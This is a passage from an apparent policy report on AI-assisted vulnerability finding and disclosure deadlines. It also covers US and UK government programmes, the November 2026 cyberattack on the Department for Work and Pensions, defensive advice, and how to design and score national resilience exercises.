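The early results from curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos had found only one vulnerability, are poor. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers had published 34 of the scanner's reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and they had yet to assess nine. They had therefore rejected 76% of the reports they had assessed, while outside firms rejected about 6% of the candidates they reviewed. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the firms count a real bug as valid even if the maintainers would never fix it. Curl is also only one program,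 and a heavily searched one. Still, if nobody checks the reports beforehand, the maintainers have to spend their own time rejecting bad ones.

Maintainers will also soon have less time to fix flaws. People who find a flaw traditionally give maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing it. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit remains seven days.

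The change is based on the idea that when one model finds a flaw, another will soon find it too. Keeping the flaw secret for a long time then does not protect users, because an attacker's model may discover it in the meantime. The ledger offers some support for this idea, as the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so much of the increase may be old duplicates that it had not yet recorded. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

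The argument against short deadlines is that they don't give overloaded volunteers more time to work. If the deadline passes without a patch, attackers can learn from the publication about a flaw that users can't yet fix. Anthropic will agree on longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, and it tries to include a patch or workaround with each report. A 30-day limit seems reasonable for a large software company with paid staff, but for volunteers it makes sense only with that kind of help. Anthropic could test the policy by publishing the share of severe flaws that maintainers patch within 30 days, before and after the change.

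### The American clearinghouse

The American government is trying to organise this flow of reports. The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. Companies take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from duplicating one another's searches, confirm the flaws they find, and coordinate which ones get patched first.

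The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them. At the launch, officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters because a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

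Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them, removes duplicates and passes them to software makers through VINCE, an existing system for private disclosure, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. On 17 September, CISA replaced VINCE with a new version that it hosts itself and that partly automates the publication of advisories, as described in SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

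Removing duplicates and false reports would help the maintainers in the queue example, because they would receive fewer reports and see the serious ones first, but they could still make only 30 repairs each week. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found similar views in August. Experts thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge because there is no public count of the flaws it has validated or helped to fix. The government could publish these totals, as Anthropic does, without revealing any individual flaw.

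Companies may also hesitate to share information about digital threats, and a 2015 law that protects them when they do is due to expire in December 2026. In November President Trump's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Cyber Shield and the new British centre

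The British government wants AI agents to do much of the work of finding and repairing weaknesses. Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, announced a national Cyber Shield in April 2026. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said the agency had a blueprint for the system and planned to have it running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

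The NCSC envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses in an organisation's systems and "blue" agents that defend those systems in real time. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents will at first only identify vulnerabilities and threats. The NCSC plans to add automated repair next, and later to have the agents detect and contain intrusions. Each organisation will keep authority over the agents on its own network. The NCSC also plans to scan the internet addresses of critical organisations for exposed weaknesses and to block known malicious websites automatically across the country.

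The first phase has a budget of £60 million, including a £25 million challenge fund for British innovation. The NCSC's new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre is meant to help the country understand and reduce its exposure to attack, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The full shield would arrive in about 2031, but the NCSC expects open-weight models with GPT-6 Astra's abilities during 2027. Britain will therefore depend for several years on ordinary patching and whatever the early phases deliver. This is a good reason to start with scanning, which is simpler than automated repair and useful by itself.

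Automated repair can also cause disruption. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action in hospitals, industrial plants and public services can be as disruptive as an attack. An agent that restarts a server to patch it could interrupt an operation or stop a production line. The NCSC says that owners will authorise what the agents do, and acknowledges that the agents must first become reliable enough for live systems. Anthropic's code-scanning product similarly requires a person to approve each fix before it goes live.

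Waiting for approval takes time, so owners could decide in advance which actions require it. An agent might block a malicious website by itself, since staff can easily undo that, but need permission to change the software on a medical device.

Ferguson also points out that AI can't make up for owners who don't know what systems they have. A hospital may not know that one of its devices contains wolfSSL, so it won't look for the patch. National scanning can find a forgotten server that faces the internet, but not equipment behind a firewall. The organisation has to search its own network for that equipment, and its suppliers have to disclose which components their products contain.

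Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what happens to a national scanner's findings, which could "disappear into the abyss". Project Glasswing's experience suggests this is a serious danger. The NERV Centre's success should be judged by how many weaknesses owners fix and how quickly, because it could find more weaknesses without making the country safer.

### The British government's pilots

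Two pilots in government have helped to fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study from June 2026, describes the first. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to search the government's public code with frontier models, helped by specialists from AISI and the NCSC. They chose public code because it had passed a review before publication, so departments could send it to an AI company with little further checking.

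The teams built their own tools. One team put each possible flaw through six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work, and a person then checked every result. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after finding that a backup mechanism existed. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had the model investigate the results, including whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses into one attack.

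The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. This excludes staff time, which probably cost more. One of the most serious findings affected the code behind an important digital service. An outsider who posted a comment on a public web page could have run their own commands on the system that builds the software, and perhaps stolen its login details. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The first pilot can account for at most 407 of the 1,000 repairs, so more than half must have come from the second.

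The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. This is encouraging for countries that can't get the strongest models. But code the government had already reviewed and published is probably in better condition than its private code, which the centre planned to include in the second phase. The results may not carry over to old systems for which departments don't have the code.

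Following up on repairs can make them much faster, as another British service shows. The government's vulnerability monitoring service alerts the people who need to fix a weakness, tells them how to fix it and tracks the problem until they do. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*, the service cut the average repair time for critical weaknesses in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, from nearly two months to eight days. The backlog of these weaknesses fell by 75%. Such repairs often only require a change of settings, so other kinds of flaw will take longer to fix. But the method needs no new AI model, and other countries could copy it immediately.

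### Proposals to speed up repair

CSIS suggests several ways for the American government to help defenders, most of which apply in other countries too. It wants Congress to require, or at least reward, searching for vulnerabilities and patching them. It also wants public money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which often lack money and technical expertise. Of these proposals, the funding most directly addresses the backlog, because it could pay people to repair software. It should probably go first to projects that many other programs depend on, since one repair there protects the most users.

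Governments can also use their purchasing to make software more secure. CSIS proposes that officials and technology companies agree on a minimum security standard, which would apply to all software the federal government buys, starting six months after the agreement. Many suppliers sell the same products to private customers, who would benefit too. The government could do this under its existing powers, but a purchasing rule has little effect on software that agencies already own or that volunteers give away.

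CSIS also proposes a new federally funded research centre to collect data on breaches and publish trends every quarter. That would help officials see which unpatched flaws attackers use and which repairs are most urgent. But a new centre will take time to set up, and CSIS wants organisations to strengthen their defences within months. In the meantime, CISA could start by analysing the incident reports it already receives.

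The last proposal is that intelligence agencies should not keep any flaws secret for spying if the government finds them while reviewing new AI models before release. CSIS recommends this because a rival country's models could find the same flaws within months. The argument for keeping a flaw secret has always been that the agency might be the only one that knows about it, which is much less likely once several countries have models that can search the same code.

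## Making essential services able to withstand an attack

Even a well-funded repair programme leaves some flaws open, so essential services must keep working after a break-in. Attackers make more than 90,000 attempts on Britain's defence systems every year, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, there would be at least nine intrusions a year. AI lets attackers make more attempts, so defences that stop the same proportion will let more intruders in. New Zealand's NCSC therefore advises organisations to assume they will be compromised.

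### How to measure resilience

Resilience is a service's ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. A strategy that promises resilience should state how anyone will know whether it has improved. Four measures cover most of what matters to the public:

- the time to detect an attack, counted from the intruder's first access
- the time to isolate it, counted from detection until the intruder can reach nothing more
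- the time to restore each service to normal
- the share of the service that keeps running in the meantime

Multiplying the share of a service that is missing by the number of days the disruption lasts gives the service-days lost. A hospital laboratory that handles 80% of its usual tests for ten days loses two service-days. One that closes completely for three days loses three, although it recovers much sooner. This total can hide serious harm if the missing 20% includes emergency tests, so an operator should also decide in advance which functions must never stop.

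The measures can conflict. Disconnecting everything is the quickest way to isolate an intruder, but it reduces the share of service to zero.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, had to make this choice in November 2026. It has around 20 million claimants and customers. On 26 November its staff noticed unusual activity. They took its online services down at about 9 pm, according to a Times journalist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident*. Pylas (2026) reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that the department confirmed two days later that the attack was deliberate.

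The department restored its services in stages. The dates below come from its own statements, including those in LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* and *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work.

| Service | Back online | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benefit and pension payments | Never stopped | None |
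| Universal Credit accounts | 2 December | Under 6 days |
| State pension and child maintenance accounts, pension credit applications | 4 December | Under 8 days |
| Online identity checks for new Universal Credit claims | Still unavailable on 2 December | At least 5 days |

The department makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth about £1.3 billion. It kept its most important function going while nearly all its public websites were down. Some claimants reported missing payments, but the department saw no indication that the attack had caused the delays.

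Staff handled some of the websites' usual work by phone and in person. The department put 600 extra people on its helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. It also promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate, and not to penalise people who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. But phone lines can replace only a small part of an online service. If one in a hundred of the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit called on the same day, there would be 84,000 calls, or 140 for each extra member of staff. The department asked people without an urgent problem to wait.

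The department probably isolated the attack quickly, since it shut down its services on the day it noticed the activity. But how long it took to detect the attack is unknown, because officials have said when they detected it but not when the intruder first gained access. The department would need very different improvements if the intruder had entered that afternoon than if they had been inside since the summer.

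Other British victims took much longer to recover. Marks & Spencer stopped online sales for about six weeks in 2025, and Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped production for five, according to LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems*. But the department probably had an easier task, because it switched off its own services as a precaution and has not reported any destroyed systems. Restarting working systems takes much less effort than rebuilding them.

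The department has found no evidence that customers' data was lost, though some of the affected systems hold personal data. It notified the data protection regulator the day after the attack. By 4 December it had also said that the attackers had accessed some internal technical login details, according to Libnanews' *Cyberattaque au Royaume-Uni*. Someone with valid login details can get back in without exploiting another flaw. This may be one reason the recovery took days, since staff have to replace every exposed login before they can safely reconnect a system.

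### AI's part in the attack, and who was behind it

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. In a weaker statement that day, Downing Street said only that the speed and nature "suggested" AI (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

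Speed alone is weak evidence that the attackers used AI. Libnanews reports that the department later based its statement about AI on the investigation, a better basis, but the evidence isn't public. The department also hasn't identified the tool or what it did. The attackers may have used a chatbot to write a script, or an agent may have carried out most of the intrusion.

The government has not named a suspect. Jacqui Smith, a minister, would not rule out the involvement of a hostile state, according to LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack*. Her answer is not evidence of state involvement, and neither is the use of AI, since criminals have similar tools.

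The department needs to know how the attackers got in, or they may use the same route again, but it could restore its services without knowing who they were. Burnham has ordered an investigation and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. He has also asked the department to carry out an expert-led review of the lessons for its own services and other departments.

### The official advice, in order

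A few days after the attack, Peter Haigh of the NCSC published seven recommendations for all organisations, prompted by the Zero Energy results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he acknowledged that none was new. New Zealand's NCSC gives much the same advice. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' June statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, presents resilience as part of keeping a business running, and the agencies also recommended faster patching and tighter control over logins.

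The combined advice below starts with an inventory, which every other step depends on, and then roughly follows the stages of an intrusion.

1. List every system and give each one an owner. This doesn't stop an intruder directly, but staff can't patch or disconnect a system they have forgotten.
2. Remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and put the others behind a secure login or private network. Attackers then find less during reconnaissance and have fewer ways in. New Zealand's NCSC considers this especially important for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and industrial equipment.
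3. Take legacy systems offline if staff can't scan, patch or monitor them. This closes an easy way in and an easy hiding place.
4. Protect logins, above all administrators' accounts, with passkeys. A passkey replaces the password with a secret stored on the user's device, so there is no password for a phishing email to steal. This interrupts first access, and also makes it harder to move from one machine to the next.
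5. Find and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, before an attacker can use them to get in.
6. Monitor the network continuously and respond quickly to anything suspicious. This is the main way to catch an intruder who is already inside.
7. Prepare to cut off compromised systems while critical services carry on. This limits how far the intruder can spread and how much damage follows.
8. Keep backups, test that they work and practise the response. These steps come too late to prevent damage, but they shorten the recovery.

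The evidence is strongest for the second, fourth and fifth steps. Together they deal with the four routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, through which 88% of incidents at large organisations began. They would prevent fewer than 88% of incidents, because some attackers would find another way in.

It is less clear how much organisations gain by patching within hours. Most successful attacks still use known flaws, many of them old, so an organisation that cuts its patching time from six months to a week probably gets most of the benefit. For the most dangerous flaws, even patching within hours can be too slow. In October, details of the PHP flaws became public before the planned patches, and the British government took some of its websites offline until it could fix them.

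Disconnecting legacy systems protects them from attackers on the internet, but it can be expensive. Many old systems in the energy sector were never meant to be online, according to ITPro. But operators may now rely on the connection to run remote sites with few staff, and without it they would have to send people out or buy new equipment.

There is little evidence on monitoring because AISI has not yet tested the strongest models against a human security team. In the clearest success for an AI defender, the agent had a head start and still took 48 minutes to contain the attack. By comparison, real criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

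There is also little public data on how much the last two steps, quick shutdowns and backups, help. The DWP attack is one good example of a quick shutdown. The best-known British case for backups is a failure. LBC's *Schools, hospitals and councils banned from paying ransom to hackers* reports that ransomware destroyed the British Library's technology infrastructure in 2023. A recent backup can undo this kind of damage if the attackers can't reach it, but it doesn't help with stolen data. Restoring it can also let the intruder back in if staff made the copy after the break-in.

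The DWP's choice to shut down almost everything shows why the seventh step deserves more attention. Trevor Dearing of Illumio said public networks are so interconnected and full of legacy systems that "the only safe option is to pull the plug" when staff can't tell how far an attacker has moved. He doesn't regard this as a long-term answer. A department that divided its network into well-separated parts could shut down the affected part and leave the rest running.

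### Pledges, the Bill and near misses

If the advice is old and sound, getting organisations to follow it is the harder problem. Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames a lack of spending. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, according to ITPro.

Voluntary pledges are unlikely to reach the companies that most need to spend. In November 2025 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked ministers to turn the voluntary code for secure software into law and to consult on compulsory incident reporting. It also called for tax relief for companies that replace legacy systems or improve their ability to keep operating, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mounting Cyber-Threats Prompt Calls For Economic Security Bill*. A year later the code was still voluntary. Tax relief would address Horne's complaint more directly than another pledge would,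 though some of the money would go to companies that had already planned the work.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make more of this compulsory. Under the version ministers introduced in November 2025, data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT would take on duties that already apply to operators in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health care. An organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72. The Bill had reached the House of Lords by October 2026 and was still going through Parliament at the end of November.

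A report after 24 hours comes too late to save the first victim, but AI agents can use one flaw against hundreds of organisations, and the report may let the NCSC warn those the attacker hasn't reached. The Bill as introduced would not have covered the DWP, because central government departments follow the Government Cyber Action Plan instead. Even if it passed, many essential services would therefore still depend on ministers enforcing their own policy.

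Ministers plan to require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks, alongside the ban on ransom payments by public bodies and infrastructure operators. They have set aside £90 million to help smaller businesses get support from the NCSC. The ban makes tested backups more important, since a hospital that cannot pay for the return of its files has to restore them itself. The ban may discourage attacks on hospitals in general, but it could prolong the disruption at a hospital that has no usable backup.

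On 12 October the government said it would take further measures on AI, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. It would use frontier models to strengthen its own defences, examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

Narayan, the AI minister, said that a major attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable". He promised to legislate where necessary but said that the country should also rely on its scientists, technology and institutions, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. This is a reasonable case for starting with steps the government can take at once, such as searching its own code for flaws. Ministers can also change guidance much faster than they can change an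 Act of Parliament.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the government had promised only to consider, explore or look at its main proposals. Even incident reporting, which she called the most modest proposal, might apply only to essential service operators that are attacked, and not to AI companies.

The DWP attack supports her second point. The department could see how fast the attackers moved but at first could only infer that they were using AI. If they used a commercial model over the internet, its developer may have a record of their instructions. If only victims had to report attacks, many reports would be like the one Burnham gave on 30 November, in which speed is the main clue that AI was used. A near miss may also be visible only to the developer, for example when its filters stop an attack before it reaches anyone.

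Ministers partly answered Polo within days by proposing a power to inspect AI companies. But inspectors have to know where to look, which they could learn from developers' reports. The government could require developers to report any incident in which their model helped to break into an essential service, and any attempt that came close. It would need to define "close" narrowly, or developers would send thousands of reports about blocked requests that had little chance of working.

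### The House of Lords committee's judgement

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* on 16 November, ten days before the DWP attack. After a nine-month inquiry, the committee judged the UK "seriously underprepared for major, interconnected threats", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reported.

The committee mainly criticises official plans for being largely out of date and treating emergencies one at a time. Government and local plans could not cope if, for example, an AI-driven cyberattack coincided with an interrupted water supply and a biological hazard, according to London Loves Business' *‘Britain is dangerously exposed’*. The committee also found that nine companies supply 94.5% of Britain's retail food through 131 distribution hubs.

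An attack on food supplies had already shown how a fault in shared software can spread. In November, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems used by supermarkets across Europe, spoiling food. Some British meat suppliers' fridges heated up overnight. Because the UK relies on so few companies and hubs, it has little spare capacity if a similar attack affects several at once.

The DWP's response is some evidence against the charge of complacency. Burnham said staff had followed a "well-rehearsed plan", and the payments continued. But this was a single emergency of the kind existing plans are meant to handle. The department fell back on its phone lines and Jobcentres, and would have had far more trouble if the attack had also cut off those lines. In October the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, had warned the public to prepare for cyber incidents that interrupt phone, internet, water and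 sewage services.

A survey of MPs by the security company NCC Group found that 51% thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks, and 47% thought it was unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure (Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*). The committee's worry is therefore widely shared in Parliament, but the survey doesn't show that it is correct, since most MPs have no special knowledge of how well a power company could recover.

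The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a senior official to support them, and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister. It also proposes a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). The stress tests look the most useful because they would produce evidence. Without measurements, an annual statement could easily become a list of government spending. The Cabinet Office said it would review the recommendations, and pointed to a public awareness campaign and a large exercise planned for 2027.

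### Designing and scoring a national exercise

A national exercise tests whether many organisations can work together to keep essential services running. It usually assumes the attackers have already got in, whereas a red team tests one organisation's defences.

The organisers choose the services and set a minimum for each, such as paying all pensions on time or keeping water running to 95% of homes. They then write a scenario and divide it into injects, which are pieces of news they give the players at set times. For example, they might tell the players that a control room has lost its screens, and later that a supplier has the same problem. A separate team plays the attacker and the outside world, and observers record when the players notice each problem, decide what to do and act.

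An exercise for an AI-enabled attack needs a different scenario from one for a traditional attack. New events should arrive minutes apart, because a team that gets an hour to discuss each problem is practising against a slow attacker. Several organisations should lose services at once through the same flaw, so that they compete for the few specialists who can help. When the players block one route, the attacker should soon try another. The organisers could also withdraw the AI model that the defenders rely on, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

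In a tabletop exercise, the cheapest format, officials sit in a room and describe what they would do. This works well for finding out who has the authority to disconnect a network. But it can't measure how long recovery takes, because officials only say they would restore from backup, which might take a week in practice. To measure that, at least some players have to rebuild a real system on spare machines from their existing backups.

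The score should consist mainly of the four measures, each compared with a target set beforehand, because a single overall grade would hide which part of the response failed. Suppose a water company aims to detect an intruder within 30 minutes and isolate the affected systems within another 30. In the exercise, its staff notice the intruder after 20 minutes, then spend three hours looking for a manager who is allowed to disconnect the pumps from the network. The company has met its detection target but missed its isolation target, and the remedy is a written rule on who can order the disconnection, which costs almost nothing.

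At the national level, organisers should also count how many services fall below their minimum at the same time, and find out which shared supplier or system caused it. This would test the Lords committee's criticism directly. Organisers should repeat the exercise with the same measures but a new scenario, because players who already know the scenario would do better even if they were no better prepared.

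Albiston Shadow, a British exercise planned for 2027 alongside a NATO exercise, will test the government's response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and sabotage. The government calls it the largest home defence exercise in recent history. The NCSC expects open-weight models with GPT-6 Astra's abilities that same year, so individual sectors should run smaller exercises without waiting for Albiston Shadow.

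The DWP can supply real results sooner. Its reviewers could publish the times of first access, detection and isolation, and the share of each service available each day. Other departments could base their targets on an actual attack, and Albiston Shadow's organisers could add failures that the DWP did not experience, starting with a phone outage.
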